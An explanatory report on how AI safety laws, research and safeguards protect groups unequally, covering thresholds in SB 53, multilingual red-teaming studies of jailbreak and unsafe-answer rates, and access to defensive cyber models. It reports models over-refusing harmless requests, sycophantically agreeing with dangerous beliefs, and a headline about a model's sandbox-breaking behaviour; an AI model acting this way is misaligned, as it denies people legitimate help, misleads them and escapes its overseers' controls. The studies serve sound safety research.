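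A capability threshold doesn't specify who would be harmed. It is useful because a developer can test for a capability before anyone gets hurt, and without forecasting how many people would die, which nobody can do with much confidence. But the test result is the same whoever the likely victims are. A model that can help an unskilled criminal break into a network has that ability whether the criminal attacks banks with large security teams or clinics with none. This omission matters little for a contagious pathogen, but more for cyberattacks and fraud, where the attacker picks the target.

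### What safety research looks for

Thresholds influence research because developers need tests for the harms their frameworks cover. Silva and Oduro argue that thresholds also determine whose harm researchers study. They used language models to sort conference papers and found that few of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people. Only 8 mentioned race, 6 of them only in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

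A model first assigned every paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A related model then read the safety and ethics papers with more detailed instructions and dropped those in which the topic was only a side note. It then recorded which harm each abstract mentioned and in what vocabulary. For race, it had to copy out the phrase it relied on, which makes the label easier to check.

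Silva and Oduro then had a model from another company label samples of the papers again. The two models agreed on whether the abstract mentioned social harm for 85% of papers, and on whether it named Black communities for nearly all of them. One of the two researchers reviewed the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 cases. Since only one person did this, nobody knows how often two human readers would have agreed. The comparison would also have missed papers that both models got wrong in the same way.

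The larger difficulty is that Silva and Oduro instructed the models to put research on social bias under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. They acknowledge that defining safety this way would itself partly produce a low count of safety papers on race. They chose this definition because developers' frameworks use it, and they tried to find measures that did not depend on it. Of the 254 papers they found with a focus on race across both fields, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, even though some of the 254 were about harm caused by safety measures, such as filters that penalise African American English.

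This second count is better evidence, but it measures which words researchers use. They may call racial harm "bias" because that is the usual word, and still take it seriously. The study also covers only the main programmes of ten conferences, so it leaves out preprints and company reports, where frontier developers publish much of their safety work. Research can also protect a group without naming it. A method that stops a model from helping someone cause a pandemic protects Black people even if the abstract doesn't mention them.

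The study's figures on what evidence papers use may be its most important for the question of unequal protection. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a set of test questions. About 1% studied human participants, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.4% audited a system, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers. Researchers who don't study the people who use a model are unlikely to notice that a safeguard works for some of them and fails for others.

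Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. The text of SB 53 supports only part of this. They cite research on a healthcare algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. The algorithm may well have harmed more than 50 people, and it would still not count as a catastrophe under the law. But a slow fraud against white pensioners would not count either. The law draws the line by how harm happens, which disadvantages any group that suffers more than others from harm that builds up gradually.

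### Do other laws cover the rest?

Defenders of narrow thresholds can reasonably reply that a law on catastrophic risk can leave discrimination and consumer harm to the laws written for them, just as a nuclear safety law leaves unfair dismissal to employment law. It is also easier to test for a few grave dangers and enforce limits on them. People who prioritize preventing extinction have a further reason to favor narrow thresholds, because other concerns could crowd it out.

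The texts fit this account. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that their duties add to those in other laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws and bills on AI are about bias, discrimination or consumer deception, so the RAISE Act is the exception. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes two separate tracks of regulation, one for frontier models and one for algorithmic fairness. The narrow scope may also have helped the laws to pass, and a broader law might have covered more people but never come into force. Illinois's law had support from both parties, safety advocates and the industry.

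Whether the other track protects people is a separate question. Colorado passed the best-known American law on it in 2024, with duties for anyone who develops or uses AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance or education. In 2026, Colorado passed a milder law, S.B. 26-189. Tech Jack Solutions describes it as a disclosure regime, in which private employers that use an algorithm to make high-stakes decisions about people must tell them so. A rejected applicant who learns an algorithm was involved still has to prove it was unfair. General discrimination laws also apply, but a victim usually has to know she was treated differently before she can use them.

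The EU's enforcement schedule weakens the reply. The EU began to enforce its rules for the most advanced models in August 2026. It has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The high-risk rules cover AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, where discrimination is a central worry. But the EU already enforces its bans on the worst practices, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and its rules for advanced models cover threats to fundamental rights.

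Congress could also weaken both American tracks. As of October 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which also describes a court fight over Colorado's law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft House bill would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies. If Congress overrode the state laws on discrimination without replacing them, the claim that other laws cover the rest would be much weaker.

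Some harms fall outside these rules even if every law stays in force, because they are neither catastrophes under SB 53 nor biased decisions about a job or a loan. For example, a gang may use a model to attack a small clinic, or a safeguard may fail in a language that few of the developer's customers speak. Police can enforce hacking laws against the gang if they find it, but those laws do not require the developer to test whether its safeguards protect clinics.

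The two tracks also apply at different times. A developer has to assess catastrophic risks before it releases a model, while a law against discrimination mostly helps people after they have suffered it. Prevention is essential for a harm that nobody can undo, such as a pandemic, while compensation may be enough for a biased loan decision. But someone who dies because a chatbot misjudged her symptoms has lost as much as someone who dies in an attack, and a lawsuit by her family comes too late to protect her.

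So the reply explains well why legislators kept the thresholds narrow. As a claim that everyone else is already protected, it is too optimistic.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A threshold sets how severe a harm must be to count, but not how likely it may be before a developer has to act. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another is certain to cause 10 separate deaths a year. The expected number of deaths is the same, since 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Only the first model poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the law does not establish whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is too high. It requires a "foreseeable and material" risk without giving a probability.

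According to CSET, the EU code also requires a developer to estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it until it is. To make that decision, the developer first needs some standard of what is acceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers' methods with established risk management standards. It finds unresolved problems in how organisations set risk criteria and how they decide whether to accept a risk. Experts disagree about the science because the technology changes so quickly, and some of the developers' practices do not fit the established standards or may even undermine them. The paper aims only to show where agreement is missing and offers no solutions.

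Ziosi and colleagues place the setting of criteria at the planning stage, before anyone has measured anything. An organisation also chooses then which effects to emphasise, whom to consult and how to judge success. If it consults only its large customers, it may set a standard that suits them. Ziosi and colleagues do not count transferring risk as mitigation, because moving a risk to someone else does not reduce harm. On that view, a measure that only drove attackers from a bank to a clinic would not make anything safer.

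The choice of criterion can determine whether unequal protection is acceptable. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the overall rate of serious harm fell to between 24 and 30 per 100,000 people, while B's rate ended at 60, 100 or 120. All three outcomes would meet a criterion of no more than 35 overall, including the one that left B in more danger than before, but none would meet a criterion of no more than 50 in each group. A developer could apply the per-group criterion only if it knew how well its safeguards worked for each group.

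## Do AI safeguards work equally well in every language and for every user?

In 2023, the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could fail far more often in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training AI models. Harmful requests in these languages could get past the safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in high-resource languages, according to a review of 50 studies (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*).

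Help with a weapon can endanger people anywhere, whatever the language of the request, but bad advice mainly harms the people who receive it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b presented toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa, a West African language.

### What has changed since 2023

Several leading models now show almost no gap between languages on one of the tests that first revealed it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 13 newer models on the harmful requests from MultiJail, a 2023 test in ten languages. The researchers collected 81,900 answers, 630 from each model in each language. They compared the share of unsafe answers in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with the share in four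 high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

The two shares differed by half a percentage point or less for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and o4-mini and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lee and colleagues state that the gap was within one point for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they list a gap of 2.8 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Open-weight models varied much more. Unsafe answers were more common in the low-resource languages by 17.4 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 9.4 points for LG's EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, and 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3. But DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 did slightly better in those languages, by 0.1 to 1.5 points, so publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily mean it will have a language gap. Llama 3.1 8B and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B are small, older models, which may matter more than their having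 open weights.

The gap can also be small when everyone is poorly protected. Across all 13 models, 24.5% of answers in the low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource ones. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train their models on requests like those in it.

Safeguards in low-resource languages still often fail in longer conversations. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes a 2026 study that found models had become much better at refusing a single harmful message in a low-resource language. Over several messages, the same models still gave harmful answers between 42% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and the language. Long conversations weaken safeguards in English too, so language cannot explain all of these failures.

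### Safer in Korean?

Surprisingly, most models in the main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. Specialists wrote 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. Translators put them all into Korean. For the 670 that referred to particular places or institutions, they also made versions that replaced the American places and institutions with Korean ones.

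Each harmful request came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained a particular dangerous detail. Each detail i had a weight wᵢ of 1, 2 or 3 according to its danger, and yᵢ was 1 if the answer contained the detail and 0 if it did not. The score for an answer was

100 × (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If the three possible details had weights of 1, 2 and 3, an answer that gave only the first two would score 100 × 3/6 = 50. A refusal scored 0.

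The average score across 14 models was about 10 points lower in Korean. All but Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Korean, and Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, at 28 points. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the average by about 4 more points.

Much of the 10-point difference seems to come from the wording of the test requests. The specialists had refined many of them in English by trying them repeatedly on mostly American models, and translation may have made them less effective. Lee and colleagues therefore shortened every request to one or two plain sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. The 10-point difference was in harm scores and the 0.9-point difference was in compliance rates, so comparing them shows only roughly how much the wording mattered.

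Even the 0.9 is an average of opposite results, and whether Korean speakers get more or less protection than English speakers depends on which model they use. The five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five general-purpose open models complied 6.0 points more often in Korean, much as 2023 research would have predicted. Of four models built in Korea, two complied less often in Korean and two showed almost no difference.

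These results cover one pair of languages, and Lee and colleagues class Korean as a medium-resource language, so they provide little evidence about Yoruba or Khmer. The leading models in the study also date from about late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

### Judging the answers

Researchers usually have other AI models judge the answers, because there are tens of thousands of them, too many to read by hand. If those models are worse at judging answers in some languages, developers know less about how well their safeguards protect speakers of those languages.

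Lee and colleagues checked their judges against people with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Two human raters had a κ of 0.87 with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 had a κ of 0.80 with the human verdicts on the original English requests but 0.65 on the Korean translations, and GPT-5.2 fell from 0.72 to 0.66. Thirteen of the 14 judges did worse on the translations, while Kanana 2, a Korean model, did about equally well on both.

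The weakness varied. When the requests also had Korean settings, two other Korean models judged them about as well as they judged the English originals. The main results came from a panel of three judges, whose scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.95 on those fully Korean requests, 0.86 on the English ones and 0.75 on plain translations. Each figure is based on only about 97 tasks. Human scorers who reviewed a sample also found less harm in Korean for all five models it covered, although only two of the differences were statistically significant. The judges therefore probably did not create the main result, but they make its size less certain.

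### What an average across languages hides

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests into 59 languages besides English and counted how often eight open models gave unsafe answers. An AI model judged every answer. The table gives the results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Average of the translated languages | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
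|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 0.0% in Swedish | 1.2% in Zulu |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 0.1% in German and Chinese | 15.5% in Yoruba |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 1.9% in Japanese | 10.3% in Basque |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 0.4% in Dutch | 16.0% in Yoruba |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0% | 3.7% in French | 24.0% in Hungarian |

Apertus-v1.5-8B, a model from a public Swiss project, looks more than twice as safe as Llama-3.3-70B on average, but the two are about equally unsafe for a Yoruba speaker. (Neuwinger and colleagues also give the Apertus average as 1.9%, but 2.3% matches their figures for the separate languages.) Fixing all of Apertus's Yoruba failures would lower its average by only 15.5/59, or about 0.3 percentage points. An average weighted by the number of users would probably fall even less, whereas a measure of the worst-protected group would show the whole improvement.

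A model's worst language is not always one with few resources. Apertus-70B did worst in Hungarian, and Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 14.5% of requests in Japanese. English is not always the safest language either. Llama gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the original English requests, well above its average for the translations. Testing only in English would have missed the problem with Olmo-3.1-32B, which gave no unsafe answers to the English originals but averaged 13.7% across the translations.

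The rates for African languages are less certain than they look in the table. Safety specialists checked a sample of the test requests in 11 languages they spoke, with one or two people for each, but none of those languages was African. The Yoruba rates depend on machine translation and an AI judge. Two judges from another model family agreed on the direction of the main results in a sample of 5,000 answers, but they might share the original judge's weakness in Yoruba.

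### Safe, or unable to understand?

A model can also avoid harm in a language only because it doesn't understand the request. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Yoruba, which has around 42 million speakers, and in Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that combines English with Nigerian languages. They translated 400 harmful English requests into both languages, more than half of them new requests about Nigerian situations. Because they did not trust automated judges in African languages, they had native speakers rate the answers for harm and for whether the model had understood.

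| Model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in Yoruba | Harmful answers in Pidgin | Yoruba requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

Qwen3 32B has the lowest rate of harm in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused only 1%. Other models with poor Yoruba repeated the question or produced unrelated stock phrases. Such a model is safe for Yoruba speakers only because it can't give them useful answers. If a developer improved its Yoruba without improving its safeguards, it could give more harmful answers.

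However, a model that understands a language better does not always give more harmful answers in it. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful answers to 6%, a smaller share than in English. GPT-4o mini also understood most of the Yoruba requests, but it refused only 1% of them, compared with 47% in English, and gave more than twice as many harmful answers as in English.

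Models understood Pidgin better because it shares many words with English, but four of the six still gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English. The models did worst on requests for ethnic, religious or gender stereotypes, giving harmful answers to 44% of them in Pidgin.

Because native speakers rated the answers, this is stronger evidence on Yoruba than an AI judge's verdict. But the published rates come from only about 120 answers for each model in each language, which leaves a margin of error of up to nine points. The ratings of whether models understood the requests also look rough. GPT-4o mini was rated as understanding only 50% of the English requests, which is hard to believe, and the raters may have counted some refusals as failures to understand. All six models are also older or smaller than today's leading ones.

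### Agreeing with a dangerous belief

Many people at risk from a chatbot aren't trying to misuse it. A user may believe that a dangerous drug is harmless and want the model to agree. Models often agree whether or not the user is right, which researchers call sycophancy.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities and drug use. The models did not write anything. For each statement by a user, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model found more likely. For a reply of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, they used the average log-probability

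S = (1/N) × (log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t_N)),

where P(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it. Dividing by N keeps a reply from winning just because it is short. The model counted as agreeing if the agreeing reply had the higher S.

All six models agreed most often in five languages that are almost absent from the usual training data, among them Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Mistral 7B chose the agreeing reply 28.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 57.2% of the time in these five. For Llama 3.1 8B the rates were 24.1% and 35.2%. The gap was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones, so training against dangerous answers had not given speakers of these languages extra protection on dangerous topics. On those topics, several models agreed more than 70% of the time in Khmer and Lao.

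Shah and colleagues call the results a collapse of safety, but choosing at random would also pick the agreeing reply half the time. A model that barely understood the text could therefore score 57% without preferring to agree. The rates above 70% are harder to explain this way. The test also used ready-made replies, so it does not show how often a model would agree in a real conversation.

Training for particular languages made a clear difference. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, agreed 19.5% of the time across 14 low-resource languages, such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, slightly less often than in high-resource languages. In the five languages it had not been built for, it agreed 56.8% of the time.

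Shah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tokenisers, the programs that split text into the pieces a model processes. A tokeniser designed mainly for English may break a Khmer word into many fragments. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, the languages with the most fragments per word tended to have the most agreement. The researchers call this causal evidence, but languages with badly fitting tokenisers usually also have little training data, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

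### Refusing harmless requests

A developer could make a model look safer in Korean by having it refuse more requests of every kind. This would increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One of the harmless requests in *ROK-FORTRESS* comes from someone whose grandmother has fallen for a scam and who wants to protect the rest of the family. Refusing this request would withhold advice that would have made people safer.

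In that study, the closed models refused 7.0% of the harmless requests in English and 11.3% in Korean. When requests in Korean also had a Korean setting, they refused 14.7%, about twice the English rate. The open models refused less often, but their rate also rose, from 4.6% to 5.9% and then 7.9%. The comparison with Korean settings is rough because it covers only the requests that referred to a particular place or institution. The testers wrote the harmless requests to resemble harmful ones, so everyday refusal rates are probably lower in both languages.

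Refusals explain only part of the lower harm scores in Korean. When Lee and colleagues excluded every refusal, the remaining answers were still less harmful in Korean for 12 of the 14 models. Korean speakers who used the closed models therefore seem to have received somewhat more protection but somewhat less help. Counting only harmful answers would not have revealed the reduction in help.

Models can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B both gave unsafe answers 0.4% of the time on average across the translated languages. But gpt-oss-20b refused 31.8% of the requests labelled harmless, while Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.5%. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because human checkers accepted only 65% of the harmless labels they reviewed.

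### Safety data and multilingual training

To train and test a safeguard in a language, developers need examples of harmful and harmless requests in that language. A dataset described as covering 14 languages may contain very little text in any one of them. Onuoha and colleagues therefore examined what 20 safety datasets contained in each of Hausa, Swahili and French.

They found no material by native speakers of Hausa or Swahili on self-harm or sexual content. One dataset includes about 1,100 prompts that translators adapted into Swahili, and its categories include self-harm, but an adapted sentence may not resemble what a Swahili speaker in distress would write. None of the datasets contained Hausa in Ajami, the Arabic-based script that some Hausa speakers use.

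The amount of data could also be misleading, because one Swahili dataset of 101,014 posts combined three older collections that were already in the audit. Quality differed even between languages that had gone through the same process. In one project that translated policy documents, the Swahili versions scored 93.3 for translation quality and the Hausa versions scored 66.4, below the project's minimum. The audit is also limited because only one person graded each language within a dataset, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

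Translated tests can also miss local dangers. Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic requests with otherwise identical versions that named local groups, institutions or events. The models failed about equally often on both versions, but often on different requests. When a model failed on only one version of a request, it was the local version about 45% of the time, and a test made by translation alone would have missed those failures.

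Training on multilingual safety data can close much of the gap. Neuwinger and colleagues first trained small open models on refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones in 44 languages, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares each model before and after both steps, on requests that were not in the training data.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Score on school mathematics |
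|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Unsafe answers fell nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included, so a developer may not need a full dataset for every language. But all three models became worse at mathematics, and Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. An English speaker who already had good protection might well notice these drawbacks but not the safety improvement.

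The gains were less consistent on tests from other researchers. On one such test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, while Apertus's fell from 82.6% to 34.6%. Llama did slightly better on one outside safety test and slightly worse on another. The large improvements in the table may therefore depend partly on how similar the training and test requests were, since the same automated process produced both.

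More data is not always better. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, training a model to refuse by imitating a stronger model made it up to 16.6 points easier to misuse, until the researchers removed ambiguous refusals from the training data. For some purposes, developers don't need to collect data in the language. In most low-resource languages, translating text into English and then checking it for abuse worked better than using a multilingual filter.

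According to another study in the review, teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even if all the new training data is harmless. Local developers who adapt an open model to Yoruba may therefore make it more useful but less safe, unless they test and retrain the safeguards afterwards.

### People who share a language

Speakers of the same language can also receive different protection. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of requests in standard German and 9.9% in Swiss German, and Apertus-70B to 8.8% and 14.6%. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B did slightly better in Swiss German, so dialect does not always weaken a safeguard. Native speakers found the Swiss German requests less natural than the standard German ones, which might account for some of the difference. In the research on African American English that Silva cites,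 the safeguard itself caused the harm.

Many people also mix languages within a sentence, as Nigerians often do with English and Yoruba. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which safeguards failed on up to 40% of harmful mixed-language requests to GPT-4, and up to 67% of those to the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now well out of date, so these figures are only a reason to test newer models the same way.

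The experiments on Korean, Yoruba and the other languages varied the language, topic or setting of a request, but did not compare users by age, education or disability. A result for "English" could hide differences between teenagers and adults, or between confident writers and people who struggle to spell, just as an average across languages hides the result for Yoruba. Researchers would have to collect requests from these groups, or study how they use the models, to find such differences.

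The experiments also did not compare free and paid versions of the same service, but they suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. Shah and colleagues argue that poor internet connections and a lack of computing equipment often keep speakers of low-resource languages from using the large models that companies run on their own servers, leaving them to rely on small models that run on a phone or personal computer. They give no figures on how many people this affects. If they are right, these users will benefit little from the fact that the language gap has nearly disappeared in models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, had the largest language gap of the 13 models in the MultiJail re-test.

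## Who gets the AI tools that defend against AI-enabled attacks?

Even a safeguard that works in every language can only stop a model from helping an attacker. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals exploit them. The same skill would help criminals, so some developers offer their strongest models for this work only through restricted-access programmes, a kind of club good open to organisations and people they have vetted.

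### Project Glasswing, April to November 2026

Anthropic began the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not offer models this capable to everyone until it had better safeguards against misuse.

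Eleven launch partners received access to the model: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change.

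By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The announcement doesn't name the countries, but the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. None of these is a low-income country, though the list is incomplete.

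Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by scale makes sense for a company that wants to reduce total harm with a limited number of places. But a hospital that serves 200,000 people falls far short of that figure, however weak its defences are. It depends on its suppliers being partners, and many of the new partners did make software that other organisations rely on.

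Membership also depended on the US government. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. On 12 June it switched off both models for all customers because the government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. After the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had restored access "for a set of US organizations".

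The programme expanded greatly in October. Under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. These rules also cover Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

| When | Who could use a Mythos model for defence | Who was mostly outside |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About 50 organisations, mainly large technology firms and keepers of critical software | Power, water, healthcare, communications |
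| Early June 2026 | About 200, including some from those sectors | Organisations whose failure would affect fewer people |
| After the export order (Mythos 5) | At first nobody, then a set of US organisations | Foreign organisations |
| From October 2026 | Organisations and individuals that pass the vetting | Users of the free plan, and organisations without the required security controls |

OpenAI runs a comparable programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. An organisation that one developer rejects can therefore try the other. But both are American, so a change in US export policy could affect both.

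### What a small organisation needs to get in

Most people who want to defend a computer system don't need Mythos. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts. But the public models block most specialised security work, because a request to test a break-in looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that one of these models, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

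Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for users who need more access. The lowest level, Defense Access, lets them study malicious software and check whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals may apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Applicants need a paid plan and proof of identity. Organisations must also confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The rules become stricter on 15 December 2026.

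A bank would easily meet Anthropic's security requirement, but a clinic with one part-time technician might not. An organisation may therefore be refused help with its security because that security is poor. Anthropic has a good reason for the requirement, since a criminal who broke into a poorly secured account could use the model.

The higher levels are for organisations that test defences by attacking them. Red Team Access requires evidence such as a recognised security certificate, or a programme that has spent at least a year paying outsiders to report flaws. Small testing firms can qualify in other ways. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top level, Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move to this level, but Anthropic advises most infrastructure operators that they don't need it.

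Price is probably a smaller obstacle than it was. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of text it reads and $40 per million it writes, 68% less than Anthropic planned to charge for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. Someone still has to run the model, judge its findings and make the repairs. A clinic without such a person could hire a security company that Anthropic has approved to use the model for customers. The company's staff would use the model and give the clinic only the finished work.

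The gap in cyber resilience between large and small organisations was already widening before these programmes existed. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 35% of small organisations considered their resilience to cyberattacks inadequate, seven times the share in 2022. Among large organisations, the share nearly halved over the same period. These are self-assessments, so they may partly reflect greater awareness of the danger. In *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026), Akshay Joshi, head of the Forum's cybersecurity centre, discusses how the gap is widening between regions as well as between large and small organisations, and how skills shortages contribute to it.

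### From a flaw to an installed repair

An organisation outside the programme can still benefit from the members' work, but how much depends on where they find flaws. At one partner bank, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This protected the bank and its customer, but not other banks. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in one product release, and these fixes protect every customer who installs it.

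Repairs to open-source software can spread furthest. Anthropic's public list of software flaws includes a high-severity one in DHIS2, a free system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect their data. A ministry that installs a repaired version becomes safer without joining Glasswing or paying for anything. The list also includes flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and in the free office software LibreOffice.

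A patch protects people only after someone finds the flaw, reports it, writes the patch and installs it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software through most of these steps.

| Step | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
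| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |
| Repairs installed by users | Not known |

The first number is a count of suspected flaws, some of which will prove false or duplicate others. The later rows aren't strictly successive stages either, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Even so, the main delay is at the repair stage, as maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

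Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, calls the results "a staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 repairs, with just 15 new ones between September and November. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the entries Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as "fixed", whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

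Garrity also misreads the rise in entries marked as duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding and repairing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise shows that Anthropic had been counting many flaws more than once.

By 22 May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 (6%) had been repaired, according to Openwall (2026), which runs a software security mailing list. By November, the share repaired had doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unrepaired had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

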